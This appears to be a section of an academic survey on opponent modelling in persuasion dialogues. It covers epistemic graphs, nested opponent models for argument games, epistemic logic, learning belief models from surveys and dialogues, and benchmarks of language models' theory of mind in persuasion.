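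### Does a model that fits everyone predict anything?

An epistemic graph's predictions come from the particular set of constraints a modeller writes, and their strength depends on what those constraints exclude. A critic may say that the formalism predicts nothing because a modeller can make a graph fit almost any listener, but this is true only of the language used to write the constraints.

For two arguments on a seven-point scale there are 49 possible pairs of ratings. If X attacks Y and nothing attacks X, the conditions from the earlier section allow the following numbers of pairs:

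| Condition | Pairs allowed, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Rational | 40 |
| Coherent | 28 |
| Semi-optimistic | 28 |
| Coherent and semi-optimistic | 7 |
| Justifiable | 1 |

A modeller who assumes only rationality is unlikely to be wrong, but learns little when the condition holds. Justifiability is a strong assumption, and people hardly ever satisfy it. Comparing coherence with semi-optimism is more informative. For a single attack, random ratings would satisfy the two equally often, but Polberg and Hunter found that people in the hospital dialogue satisfied semi-optimism up to twice as often as coherence. People therefore seem to give arguments more belief than coherence allows, and a modeller could start by assuming this about a new listener.

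The critic's objection applies equally to modellers who defend the ideal reasoner by adding private objections to the graph. If they can add these objections after seeing the answers, their theory rules out only accepting both an argument and its attacker. The explanation that Rachel has an unseen objection is worth more if the modeller commits to it beforehand and predicts, for example, that a general recommendation of the classes won't change her belief.

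A fair test would fix the constraints using the first part of a conversation and then predict the listener's remaining answers. The predictions should also be better than those of a simple rule that people stay on the side they started on. In the hospital dialogue, 75 per cent of participants disagreed at all five stages with the claim that staff do not need the vaccine, and 17.5 per cent agreed at all five, so the rule would have been right about at least 92.5 per cent of participants. To improve on it, a model would have to identify in advance the few people who change sides, or predict the smaller changes in degree that the rule ignores.

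## Modelling what another agent knows and what it thinks you know

A degree of belief describes a listener who is already considering an argument. To predict what the listener will say next, a modeller also has to estimate which arguments they have available and what reply they expect. People often hold back an objection because they think the other side can answer it, so what they say depends on what they believe about the other side.

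Grossi and van der Hoek (2012), in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, give a courtroom example with four arguments:

- A: The witness saw the defendant leave the crime scene a few minutes after the murder.
- B1: The witness is short-sighted, so she is unreliable.
- C1: She was wearing her glasses.
- B2: The scene was unlit, and she was too far away to recognise the defendant.

B1 and B2 both attack A, C1 attacks B1, and nothing attacks B2. The prosecution puts forward A, and the two sides take turns attacking the last argument until one has no reply. The prosecution cannot force a win, because the defence can choose B2. But if the defence chooses B1, the prosecution answers with C1 and wins. Grossi and van der Hoek call choosing B1 a mistake. A defence lawyer who has not heard about the glasses could easily make it, and the prosecutor would like to know how likely that is.

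### Ann, Bob and a mistaken belief

Suppose Ann is the prosecutor and Bob is the defence lawyer. Ann can put forward A or leave the witness out of her case. She scores +1 if the judge accepts A, −1 if the judge rejects it, and 0 if she leaves the witness out. Bob knows both objections but has time to raise only one, and Ann can answer only B1.

If Bob knows which objection Ann can answer, he will choose B2, the judge will reject A, and Ann will score −1. In that case, she should stay silent. But Bob may not know about the glasses, and may wrongly think Ann can answer B2 by proving that a street lamp lit the scene (call this reply C2). He will then choose B1, Ann will answer it, and she will score +1.

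Let q be the probability that Bob is mistaken in this way, and 1 − q the probability that he is well informed. Asserting A is then worth

q × 1 + (1 − q) × (−1) = 2q − 1.

Ann should speak if q is above 0.5. At q = 0.7, for example, speaking is worth 0.4.

The well-informed Bob and the mistaken Bob know the same objections, and may believe A, B1 and B2 to the same degrees. If so, a belief distribution over those three arguments would be identical for both, and Ann could not use it to decide whether to speak.

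### Knowledge, goals and a nested model

Oren and Norman's opponent models can represent both what an agent knows and what it thinks the other agent knows. Each model is a triple M = (K, u, N), where K is the set of arguments the agent knows, u represents its goals by giving a number to each way the dialogue can end, and N is its model of the other agent. N can have the same three parts, and the nesting stops at a model that contains no other model.

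To choose a move, Oren and Norman adapted a search algorithm called M*, which is a variant of minimax. Minimax is a standard method for two-player games. It looks ahead through the possible sequences of moves and assumes that the opponent always picks the reply that is worst for the player. M* instead predicts the reply from the opponent model. Let V_M(d) be the value of the dialogue so far, d, to the agent with model M. The calculation has three cases:

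1. If the dialogue is over, V_M(d) = u(d).
2. If it is this agent's turn, V_M(d) is the highest value of V_M(d + m) among the legal moves m that the agent can make with the arguments in K.
3. If it is the other agent's turn, the algorithm first finds the move m* that the other agent would choose, which is the one with the highest V_N(d + m). Then V_M(d) = V_M(d + m*).

The third case makes the method recursive. Ann predicts Bob's move by running the same calculation with his goals and his model of her, then judges the result by her own goals.

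The mistaken Bob believes that Ann knows C2 but not C1. He calculates that she would answer B2 but have no reply to B1, so he chooses B1. Ann then continues the calculation with the arguments she really has, including C1, and gets +1. This takes two levels: a model of Bob and, inside it, Bob's model of Ann. A third level would matter only if Bob draws conclusions from Ann's decision to speak.

Under minimax, Ann assumes that Bob will always choose B2, so she always stays silent. This is safe, but it makes no use of what she knows about Bob. Li, Zanuttini and Ventos (2024), in *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information*, analyse a small game in which the opponent has private information. A player who assumes nothing about the opponent's strategy can guarantee an average of 0.4 with the best fixed plan. Against one particular strategy that the player knows in advance, a different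 plan earns 1. Their payoffs imply that this second plan guarantees only 0.2 if the opponent does something else, so a player with a wrong model can do worse than a player with none.

A model of another agent can be wrong about its goals. In the approach Hadjinikolis and colleagues describe, the modeller infers the other agent's strategy from its goals. If Bob cares more about a short trial than about this witness, he may not object to A. If he uses the first objection that comes to mind, the modeller will not be able to predict it even from a correct account of his goals.

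### Several possible opponents

Rienstra and colleagues developed this idea in three steps. The first uses a single nested model of the opponent, as above. Ann would have to settle on one model of Bob, and she would make the same choice whether she was 55 or 95 per cent sure that the model was right.

Their second model attaches probabilities to several possible opponents. In the notation used above, the single N becomes a list N1, …, Nk with probabilities that sum to 1, and the third case of the calculation becomes an average:

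V_M(d) = Σ P(Ni) × V_M(d + mi*),

where mi* is the move that an opponent of type Ni would make. With the two versions of Bob, this gives 2q − 1.

The models in the list can contain their own probabilities. Bob may give probability s to Ann being able to answer only B2, and 1 − s to her being able to answer only B1. He does best to choose B1 whenever s is above 0.5, so he makes the same choice whether he leans slightly towards the wrong view or is certain of it. Ann therefore needs to estimate the probability that s is above 0.5, but not how far above it is.

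In a longer dialogue, each reply is also evidence about which opponent model is right. If Bob opens with B1, Ann can rule out the model in which he is well informed and plan the rest of her case accordingly. In their search, Li and colleagues multiply the prior probability of each kind of opponent by the probability that it would have made the moves so far. Rienstra and colleagues also update the opponent model with the arguments that the modeller puts forward or receives. *Reasons and options for updating an opponent model in persuasion dialogues* (Black and Hunter, 2015) discusses this method.

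If Ann has no basis for choosing a value of q, she can use either of two methods from Li and colleagues, which can lead her to opposite choices. In the first, she prepares for the worst opponent she considers possible. Speaking could lose her 1 against that opponent, so she stays silent. In the second, she only ranks the opponents by plausibility, and uses a less plausible one to break ties. If she ranks the mistaken Bob first, she speaks, because speaking earns +1 against him and silence earns 0. This ranking treats the well-informed Bob as negligible, a strong assumption when a single error would lose her the witness.

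### Objections that the modeller cannot state

The third model of Rienstra and colleagues adds virtual arguments, the placeholders for unknown arguments discussed earlier with Rachel's objection to yoga. The modeller presumes that the opponent may have an unknown argument that would attack or defend a known one. Rienstra and colleagues describe the result as a primitive notion of risk.

Suppose there is a probability v that Bob has a third objection that Ann has never thought of, that he would use it if he had it, and that she could not answer it. If this is independent of his view of her, speaking is worth

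(1 − v)(2q − 1) − v = 2q(1 − v) − 1.

At q = 0.7 and v = 0.2, the value of speaking is 0.12, so Ann should speak. At v = 0.3, the value falls to −0.02, so she should stay silent. If she left out the virtual argument, she would put the value of speaking at 0.4.

Choosing v is difficult because Ann does not know what the objection is and so cannot examine it. She might estimate v from her record in similar cases, such as how often a defence lawyer has surprised her, but she cannot learn from it whether this particular witness has a weakness she has missed.

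A placeholder also solves a puzzle about Bob's mistaken belief that Ann has the reply about the street lamp (C2). If her model of him consists of actual arguments, she must be able to state C2 to attribute that belief to him, which raises the question of why she cannot use it against B2. Here, she can state the claim but has no evidence for it, a distinction that is lost when a model treats an argument as a single node. If she did not know what reply Bob feared, she could still represent his belief with a virtual argument that attacks B2.

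Rienstra and colleagues implemented the three models and tested them in simulated dialogues on random graphs of up to ten arguments. Agents with the more expressive models performed better, which is evidence that the extra detail is useful when it is accurate and the opponent chooses the best move given what it knows, as the method assumes. Real listeners often argue differently, and a ten-argument graph is small, though that limit was typical of the time. *An Automated Planning Approach for Generating Argument Dialogue Strategies* (Daub, 2016) reports that the available methods for generating strategies handled only about ten arguments.

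Daub also points out that asserting an argument can disadvantage the speaker if the opponent can use it. For instance, if Ann mentions the glasses before anyone has questioned the witness's eyesight, the well-informed Bob loses nothing and the mistaken Bob learns that he should choose B2.

### Working out which arguments a listener can build

All these models need a list of the arguments that the listener knows. Recording every argument the listener has used leaves some out, because the listener can combine those arguments into new ones. *Estimating Second-Order Arguments in Dialogical Settings*, by Hosseini, Modgil and Rodrigues, shows this with an example, adapted here to the flu vaccine. Suppose a parent says on one occasion that the leaflet lists thimerosal, so the vaccine contains mercury, and on another that the vaccine contains mercury, so it is harmful. The parent can evidently join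 the two and argue from the leaflet to the harm. A doctor who had stored the two arguments as unconnected nodes would not expect this third argument.

Hosseini and colleagues call an agent's model of another agent's arguments second-order arguments, and build them from the premises and inference rules that the other agent probably has. *Assigning Likelihoods to Interlocutors' Beliefs and Arguments*, the longer account of their 2016 work at King's College London, takes these likelihoods from two sources.

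The first way to estimate the likelihood that a listener holds a premise is from conversation. If the listener has used the premise in a dialogue with the modeller, the likelihood is 1. If the modeller has asked about the premise and the listener did not have it, the likelihood is 0. If a third party reports that the listener holds it, the likelihood can be the modeller's degree of trust in that party.

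The second source is other people who resemble the listener. A group is a set of agents with some property in common, such as being lawyers, and a community is a combination of groups. Suppose a modeller has asked 20 people at several legal firms about a technical point of law:

| People asked | Knew the point | Did not know it |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 10 | 0 |
| Paralegals | 5 | 2 |
| Other staff | 0 | 3 |

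Simple proportions give 1 for lawyers, 5/7 = 0.71 for paralegals, and 15/20 = 0.75 for anyone who works at a legal firm. The last figure is misleading because a receptionist, who belongs only to the widest community, would get a likelihood of 0.75 even though none of the three people in the same position knew the point.

Hosseini and colleagues correct this by crediting each person's knowledge to the community that best explains it. They first fix the highest score, the lawyers' score of 1, and stop counting the ten lawyers as evidence for any other community. The score for all staff falls to 5/20 = 0.25. The paralegals now have the highest remaining score, 0.71, so the procedure fixes that score and stops counting them too. Nobody who knew the point is left, so the score for all staff becomes 0. Someone who is both a lawyer and a paralegal, a combination absent from the data, gets the higher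 of the two scores, 1.

The scores do not reflect how much evidence there is. If the modeller had asked only one accountant, who knew the point, accountants would score 1, the same as the lawyers score from ten cases. The number of communities also doubles with every property, so ten properties give 1,024 combinations. Hosseini and colleagues expect software agents in specialised fields to need few properties, but acknowledge that the number may be a problem when modelling people.

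The modeller estimates the likelihood that the listener can build a whole argument by combining the likelihoods of its parts. In one of the framework's examples, the parts have likelihoods of 1, 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 1, and the combined likelihood is the minimum, 0.5. The framework also permits multiplying them, which gives 0.4. The minimum is the highest value that the separate likelihoods allow, and is right only if everyone who has the rarest part also has all the others. Multiplication is right if the parts are independent. People who know one technical point of law tend to know others, so the correct value will often lie between the two.

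### Leaving out what the listener already has

A speaker can use these likelihoods to shorten an argument into an enthymeme. In Hosseini and colleagues' method, the speaker goes through the parts of the argument, starting with the largest, and leaves out any part the listener is likely enough to be able to build. With a threshold of 0.8, a speaker who relies on the technical point of law would omit it when talking to a lawyer but state it to a paralegal.

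The listener then has to reconstruct the full argument. Several complete arguments may fit the shortened one, so the listener looks for one whose missing parts the speaker probably knows. Even if speaker and listener estimate each other's knowledge reasonably, they can end up with different arguments, as happened to the participants who read "do not need the vaccine" in two ways. To prevent this, the speaker would have to model what the listener thinks the speaker knows. Hosseini and colleagues mention this higher-order modelling but leave both it and tests on people to others.

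A listener can also be aware of a premise without believing it, like the second parent, who knew the doctor's reply about mercury but rejected it. If a speaker leaves out a precedent because a lawyer already knows it, the lawyer may fill it in, think it doesn't apply, and reject the argument for that reason. A persuader therefore needs to estimate what the listener believes as well as these likelihoods.

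### Epistemic logics for argument graphs

Some researchers describe the same situations with epistemic logic instead of probabilities. This branch of logic deals with what agents know or believe, including what they know about one another. Schwarzentruber, Vesic and Rienstra applied it to argument graphs in *Building an Epistemic Logic for Argumentation* (2012) so that agents could reason about which arguments others have and what those others know about everyone else's arguments.

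The basic idea is to list possible states, each specifying which arguments every agent has, and to record which states each agent cannot rule out. An agent knows a statement if the statement is true in every state the agent cannot rule out. The completions of an incomplete graph, from the discussion of Rachel, work in much the same way for a single modeller.

Let K_Ann φ mean that Ann knows φ, and let g stand for "Ann has the reply about the glasses". That Ann does not know whether Bob knows about this reply is then

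¬K_Ann K_Bob g ∧ ¬K_Ann ¬K_Bob g.

The formula does not give the probability that Bob knows g. It also differs from K_Ann ¬K_Bob g, which means that Ann knows Bob does not know g. A belief distribution over the arguments in the case cannot represent either statement. The second model of Rienstra and colleagues can represent both, but only to the depth of nesting that the modeller has specified.

Logic also defines common knowledge exactly, as something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on without end. If Ann mentions the glasses in open court, they become common knowledge. If a clerk instead tells Bob about them privately, Bob's choice changes but Ann's estimate of it does not, so she may put the witness forward and lose. Proietti and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *Dynamic epistemic logics for abstract argumentation*, model such events, including what happens when agents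 place different levels of trust in a source. Herzig and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *Multi-Agent Abstract Argumentation Frameworks With Incomplete Knowledge of Attacks*, consider agents who know the arguments but may have missed some of the attacks between them, for example because a premise is unstated.

In the usual logic of knowledge, which Herzig and Yuste-Ginel use, whatever an agent knows is true. This logic can describe Bob if he has not heard about the glasses, but not if he is wrongly sure that Ann has proof of a street lamp. A logic of belief can describe both cases because it allows beliefs to be false.

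Ann cannot decide what to do using either kind of logic alone. Her decision depends on whether q is above or below 0.5, and logic can establish only that she considers both versions of Bob possible. Logic is more useful when a conclusion holds in every state she considers possible. If she could also answer B2, she could prove that speaking is safe against both objections without estimating anything about Bob.

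### How many levels are worth modelling

In principle the nesting never has to stop. Ann's decision can change at the next level down, because Bob may learn something from the fact that she speaks at all. In the mistaken Bob's picture, she has no reply to B1. If he also assumes that she expects him to exploit this, she ought to have stayed silent. Her decision to use the witness is therefore a reason for him to doubt his picture of her, and he may switch to B2. If a mistaken Bob does so with probability r, speaking is worth

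2q(1 − r) − 1,

which at q = 0.7 and r = 0.3 is −0.02. Ann can only allow for this if her model of Bob includes his model of her model of him.

People seem to have trouble at about this depth. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, in *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, note that nesting can be unlimited in theory but that people have difficulty using higher orders. In later simulations of competitive games (2013), the same researchers found that agents gained clearly from the first two orders but less and less from further ones.

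Experiments on games suggest similar numbers. In the cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), a player at level 0 does not reason about others, and a player at each higher level assumes that all others are at lower levels. The levels follow a Poisson distribution, and an average level of about 1.5 fitted the data from many games. With that average, the model puts 22 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1, 25 per cent at level 2 and 19 per cent at higher levels. These games had fixed payoffs and few moves, so people may do better in a familiar kind of conversation or worse in a long one.

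The amount of computation depends less on depth than on how many different opponents the modeller considers at each level. If Ann considers three possible Bobs, each of whom considers three possible Anns, there are 9 combinations at two levels and 81 at four. If she instead assumes one typical player for each level, she needs only one calculation per level, starting with what a level-0 player does and then finding the best reply to each level in turn. Once the modeller has the opponent's possible strategies and their probabilities, the search takes fairly little computation. Li and colleagues show that its running time grows in proportion to the number of strategies and the size of the tree of possible dialogues, though the tree grows very quickly with the length of the dialogue.

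Assuming too much depth can also hurt the modeller. If Ann sets r at 0.3 and Bob never thinks about why she spoke, she stays silent and gives up an expected gain of 0.4. For most listeners, it therefore seems reasonable to model only what they know and believe and what they think the persuader knows, and to go deeper only for experienced opponents such as trial lawyers. Errors at the deeper levels also tend to do less harm. At q = 0.7 and r = 0, an error of 0.1 in q changes the value of speaking by 0.2, while the same error in r changes it by 0.14, because r matters only if Bob is mistaken.

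## Building a first model of another agent from data

The opponent models in the examples so far used invented numbers, such as 0.8 for a parent's belief in C or 0.7 for the chance that Bob is mistaken. In practice, a modeller has to estimate these numbers, preferably before the listener has said anything. Researchers have tried using surveys of similar people, records of earlier conversations, rules that a program learns from survey answers, and language models.

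### Asking similar people

Suppose six people rate their belief in an argument as 0.6, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7. The average is 0.617, but keeping only the average would lose the information that they nearly agree. Hadoux and colleagues, who give this example, fit a beta distribution to the ratings. Hadoux and Hunter introduced the method earlier, in *Learning and Updating User Models for Subpopulations in Persuasive Argumentation* (2018).

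A beta distribution is a curve over the values from 0 to 1, and two parameters, α and β, determine its shape. Its height at x is proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1),

and its mean is α / (α + β). In the method of moments, the modeller chooses α and β so that the curve has the same mean m and variance v as the answers:

k = m(1 − m) / v − 1, α = mk, β = (1 − m)k.

For the six answers, the calculation is:

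- m = 3.7 / 6 = 0.617
- v = 0.00472, the average squared distance from the mean
- k = 0.2364 / 0.00472 − 1 = 49.1
- α = 30.3 and β = 18.8

The curve has a single narrow peak, with about 95 per cent of its area above 0.5. A new listener from the same population therefore probably believes the argument, though not strongly.

The hump is narrow because the six people gave similar answers. Six hundred answers in the same proportions would give exactly the same curve. The curve therefore shows how much people differ but not the modeller's uncertainty from asking so few. Dividing by five instead of six when calculating the variance, a common correction for small samples, lowers the parameters to 25.1 and 15.6.

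Hadoux and colleagues used the method for a program that discusses whether British universities should charge students £9,000 a year. They wrote 146 arguments and had people rate them on a slider from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One argument was that university education is an investment in the whole country's economy, so everyone should contribute to it. The ratings clustered at both ends of the scale and also in the middle. A single beta curve can have a hump in the middle or rise towards both ends, but it cannot do both, so Hadoux and colleagues added two curves together:

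| Component | Weight | α | β | Mean | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.21 | Rises towards both ends, mostly near 0 |
| Second | 0.85 | 3.41 | 3.38 | 0.50 | A broad hump in the middle |

The result is a mixture of beta distributions. The fitting program looks for the set of components that best describes the ratings, penalizing complexity to avoid adding a component for every quirk in the data.

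Mixtures are useful when a population contains groups with different views, because a persuader can try to work out which group a new listener belongs to. Hadoux and colleagues suggest doing this with information already available, such as a medical record. The first component here does not fit their description of each component as a more homogeneous subpopulation, because its parameters put about 64 per cent of its members below 0.1 and about 8 per cent above 0.9. These people hold extreme views at opposite ends of the scale, so a persuader would need to treat the two ends differently.

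The survey also doesn't show how many people believe both an argument and its attacker, only how many believe each one. Hadoux and colleagues divided the arguments into 13 groups and recruited 80 people to rate each group. They put each argument and its attacker in different groups so that people would judge each argument by itself.

### Learning from earlier conversations

Conversations can show which arguments people tend to use together. Hadjinikolis and colleagues give an example about choosing a restaurant. Someone suggests an Indian restaurant because a chef recommended it in the newspaper (A). The modeller objects that one chef's opinion isn't trustworthy, and the other person replies that this chef won a national award (C). The modeller then objects that Indian food is oily, and the other person replies that it is made from natural fats (E). If someone else later cites the same newspaper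 article, the modeller can reasonably expect that they may also know about the award.

To make such predictions, the modeller builds what Hadjinikolis and colleagues call a relationship graph. It has a node for each argument that other people have used against the modeller. An arrow runs from A to C if someone used A and then C in the same line of dispute, no more than a chosen distance apart. Here there are arrows from A to C and from A to E, but none between C and E, which answer different objections. The weight of an arrow is

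w(A, C) = (number of people who used A followed by C) / (number of people who used A).

If ten people cited the article and four of them went on to mention the award, the weight is 0.4.

When two arguments that the listener is known to have both point to a new one, the modeller combines the weights as though they were independent. With weights of 0.7 and 0.4, the likelihood that the listener knows the new argument is 0.7 + 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.82. Suppose this argument is X, and another candidate, Y, has a likelihood of 0.6. There are four ways to extend the opponent model:

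| Arguments added | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.82 × 0.6 = 0.492 |
| X only | 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.328 |
| Y only | 0.18 × 0.6 = 0.108 |
| Neither | 0.18 × 0.4 = 0.072 |

Hadjinikolis and colleagues add the most likely set, X and Y, although the chance that the listener knows exactly this set is slightly less than even. They also store 0.82 and 0.6 as confidence values, so a persuader can still plan for the other possibilities.

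The formula for combining weights needs a term for every combination of arrows, so the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of arrows. Hadjinikolis and colleagues therefore use a Monte Carlo approximation, which estimates a probability by repeated random trials. In each trial, the program accepts each arrow with a probability equal to its weight, and adds an argument if it accepts any arrow leading to it. The estimate is the share of trials in which the program adds the argument. They calculate that about 385 trials are enough to come within 0.05 of the exact value with 95 per cent confidence, whatever the size of the graph. On randomly generated graphs, the average error was below 0.1 after 15 trials.

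The approximation seems unnecessary. If the arrows are independent, as Hadjinikolis and colleagues assume, the probability that at least one applies is 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each does not. For the weights 0.7 and 0.4, this is 1 − 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.82, and each further arrow adds only one multiplication. The measured error is only the difference between the estimate and the formula's result, so finding out how often a listener knows the predicted argument would require testing the method on real conversations.

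Two problems would affect such a test. After a single conversation every weight is 1, so the predictions mean little until the modeller has talked to many people. The second problem is that people mention the chef's award only if someone questions the chef, so those who never face that objection seem not to know about the award. Hadjinikolis and colleagues reduced this problem in their 2015 version by counting only the times someone had replied to the first argument.

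The 2015 version also adds arrows between arguments that attack the same target. Suppose B and C are both objections to one of the modeller's arguments. Three people raise B, two of them also raise C, and nobody else raises C. The weight from B to C is 2/3, and the weight from C to B is 1. If two arguments are also logically related, for example because they have the same conclusion, the modeller increases the weight. An observed weight of 0.4 and a logical weight of 0.4 give a combined weight of 0.64. Some increase is reasonable because people know more arguments than they use, but Hadjinikolis and colleagues left testing its size to future work.

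### Learning constraints from survey answers

If each person in a survey rates several related statements, a program can also learn epistemic constraints, which describe how one belief depends on others. Anthony Hunter proposed a method for learning them in 2020, and Xiao Chi extended it in *A Filtering-based General Approach to Learning Rational Constraints of Epistemic Graphs*.

In Hunter's method, the modeller chooses a target statement and lists the statements that might influence it. The program turns each person's answers into an if-then rule. For instance, someone who believes X, does not believe Y and believes the target Z yields the rule

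p(X) > 0.5 ∧ p(Y) ≤ 0.5 → p(Z) > 0.5.

The program then checks each rule against everyone's answers, using three measures:

- **Support** is the share of people who satisfy the "if" part.
- **Confidence** is the share of those people who also satisfy the "then" part.
- **Lift** is the confidence divided by the share of all people who satisfy the "then" part.

Suppose that, out of 100 people, 50 satisfy the "if" part of a rule, 75 satisfy the "then" part, and 45 satisfy both. The rule's support is 0.5, its confidence is 45 / 50 = 0.9, and its lift is 0.9 / 0.75 = 1.2. In the experiments, a rule needed support above 0.4, confidence above 0.8, and lift above 1. The program keeps the simplest of the rules that pass.

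Chi allowed finer degrees of belief, so that a rule can express strong disbelief as p(X) ≤ 0.25. Chi also added a filter that removes irrational rules before the program measures their quality. A rule is irrational if, for example, the person believes both the target and a statement that attacks it, or disbelieves the target while believing a statement that supports it.

The filter works only if someone has drawn the right arrows between statements. In one dataset, from a Spanish study on using Wikipedia in university teaching, Chi treats "My colleagues use Wikipedia" as support for "Articles in Wikipedia are reliable". One participant rated the first statement 0.7 and the second 0.3, so the filter rejects the resulting rule. But people can reasonably think that their colleagues use an unreliable source. Chi uses the filter because most people in a survey may be mistaken or lying. That is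 a good reason if the modeller wants to know what people ought to believe, but a model of an opponent should also include the opponent's mistakes.

The other dataset comes from an Italian study of political attitudes. Chi trained the program on 80 per cent of each dataset, kept 20 per cent for testing, and repeated the procedure ten times. The table gives the results for five target statements, with degrees of belief divided only at 0.5:

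| Target (study) | Confidence, Hunter's method | Confidence, with filter | Lift, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sys2 (Italy) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| Dw6 (Italy) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Qu3 (Spain) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| BI1 (Spain) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.15 |
| Use3 (Spain) | 0.83 | 0.84 | 1.13 |

Dividing a rule's confidence by its lift gives the base rate, which is the share of people overall who satisfy the "then" part. For the rule with a confidence of 0.96 and a lift of 1.03, the base rate is about 93 per cent, so a modeller who ignored the "if" part would do almost as well. For the other four targets, the base rates are between 72 and 79 per cent, and the rules improve on them by about 9 to 12 percentage points. Using nine dividing values instead of one raised the lift for Dw6 to 1.24 while the confidence stayed at 0.88, so finer degrees can make the rules more informative, though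 they made no difference for BI1.

The filter hardly changed the results. Chi concludes that most people's beliefs agree with the graph, but the thresholds may also explain this. A rule that applies to fewer than 40 per cent of people fails a threshold with or without the filter, and few people hold unusual combinations of beliefs. For the same reason, the method is unlikely to learn a rule that describes someone like Rachel, who rejected the yoga classes because she uses a wheelchair.

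### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate a listener's beliefs from a transcript, without a survey or a collection of earlier dialogues on the topic. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PersuasiveToM*, tested eight models on 525 dialogues in which one character tries to persuade another, for example to visit a botanical garden. The models answered multiple-choice questions after each turn. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with three graduate students:

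| Question | Chance | GPT-4o | GPT-4o, told to think step by step | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does the persuader think the listener's attitude is? | 25% | 89% | 84% | 92% |
| What does the listener think the persuader's attitude is? | 25% | 80% | 84% | 88% |
| Is the listener likely to agree, unlikely to, or neutral? | 33% | 50% | 69% | 85% |

The last question matters most to a persuader, and GPT-4o was furthest behind the students on it. It answered correctly at every turn in 19 per cent of dialogues, compared with 61 per cent for the students. Telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy on single turns but lowered the share of dialogues with every turn correct to 7 per cent. Models made most of their mistakes in the middle of the dialogue, when the listener was wavering.

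These scores do not directly measure how well a model estimates a real person's beliefs, because language models wrote the dialogues and the listeners are fictional. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, supplied the answer key for the question of whether the listener was likely to agree, after three students had labelled 25 dialogues as a guide. A model that disagreed with the key may sometimes have given the more sensible answer.

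In *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a language model drafted the labels, then volunteers who had passed a test revised them and discussed difficult cases. The resulting dataset has 504 dialogues. The labels record the listener's beliefs as short statements for or against the proposal, such as "attending the activity is interesting" or "uncertain about the benefit of the activity". These are closer to an opponent model than a single attitude is, because the persuader can see from them which objection to answer. A small model, Qwen3-8B, was given knowledge from earlier dialogues and made to infer the listener's desires before their beliefs. It outperformed GPT-5 by 22.8 per cent on beliefs but by only 1.2 per cent on desires.

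Part of the advantage on beliefs may come from learning the annotators' rules, which keep an objection in the listener's model until someone in the dialogue addresses or mitigates it. But a listener can give up an objection without coming to agree, as the first parent did, so a system trained on these labels could overestimate the effect of its replies.

Reading a transcript is also easier than finding out what someone believes by talking to them. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tests the harder task with a game called MindGames. A persuader wants a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals, which differ in their effects on three things the listener may like or dislike. The listener doesn't know four of the nine facts about these effects. Learning two of these four facts would lead the listener to choose the persuader's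 proposal, but learning all four would lead them to choose a different one. The persuader therefore has to find out what the listener knows and wants before deciding what to reveal.

The listener was a program with fixed preferences that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. In one version of the game, the persuader could see the listener's knowledge and preferences, and in the other they were hidden. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the test with OpenAI's o3 and compared it with the 124 people from the first study:

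| Persuader | Success when the listener's state was visible | Success when it was hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

o3 was much better than people at using a model of the listener that someone else supplied, but failed when it had to build one. In the hidden version, it asked fewer questions than people did (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). Moore and colleagues take this as evidence that o3 lacks a causal understanding of other minds, but they acknowledge that it may instead have had trouble with planning over several steps or with such an uncooperative listener. A designer could get round the problem by having the program ask a fixed set of questions first and giving the answers to the language model.

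Companies have released stronger models since GPT-5 and o3, so a newer model might ask better questions. The human participants also failed in most games, which suggests the task is hard even for those who understand other minds well.

### Simulated listeners

The listener in MindGames is simulated. GPT-4o classified each message as revealing a fact, asking a question or neither, and a fixed rule then chose the proposal that best suited the listener's preferences. Hadoux and colleagues also simulate listeners, by drawing beliefs at random from the beta mixtures, to help their program plan. A modeller can also tell a language model to answer as a person with certain beliefs, such as a parent who thinks the flu vaccine contains mercury. With a simulated listener, the modeller knows the true beliefs and can check an estimate exactly, which is rarely possible with a person.

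The drawback of a simulated listener is that real people may react differently. When Moore and colleagues replaced the program with people who played the same role, o3 did better than human persuaders, reversing the result of the hidden version. Testing o3 only on the simulated listener would have led to the wrong conclusion about how it does with people.

The people playing the listener did not follow their roles reliably either. Moore and colleagues excluded 182 of 366 completed games because the listener's first choice, before any persuasion, was not the proposal that best fitted their assigned preferences. Some of these listeners may have misread the instructions or added up the effects incorrectly. Either way, a simulated listener that always acts on its stated beliefs is more consistent than the human listeners were in about half of the games.

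### From a group to one person

An accurate survey of a population can still be little help in predicting what the next listener believes. In the mixture for the argument about the economy, about 46 per cent of people have a belief above 0.5. If a modeller knew this mixture exactly but knew nothing else about a new listener, the best guess would be that the listener doesn't believe the argument, and that guess would be right about 54 per cent of the time.

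More information about the listener can help a modeller predict their beliefs. Hadoux and colleagues asked 110 people to rank concerns such as student well-being and government finances, and trained decision trees to predict these rankings from personality, age, sex and other details. A modeller could try to predict beliefs in the same way, but dividing people into narrower groups leaves fewer in each. Splitting 80 raters by sex, student status and three age bands gives twelve groups with fewer than seven people each on average, so one unusual answer can change the fitted curve considerably.

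The data may also fail to show what people believe. Hadoux and colleagues asked for a single rating covering an argument's information, reasoning and conclusion, so a middling score could come from someone who accepts the facts but not the inference. Their attention checks catch careless respondents, but not those who give the answer they think is respectable. In conversations, people may say things they don't believe. Hadjinikolis and colleagues assume that speakers are sincere, and a language model reading a transcript has no evidence beyond the same words, so both methods can mistake an insincere concession for a belief. Anonymous surveys are less prone to this error because respondents aren't trying to win or get out of an argument.

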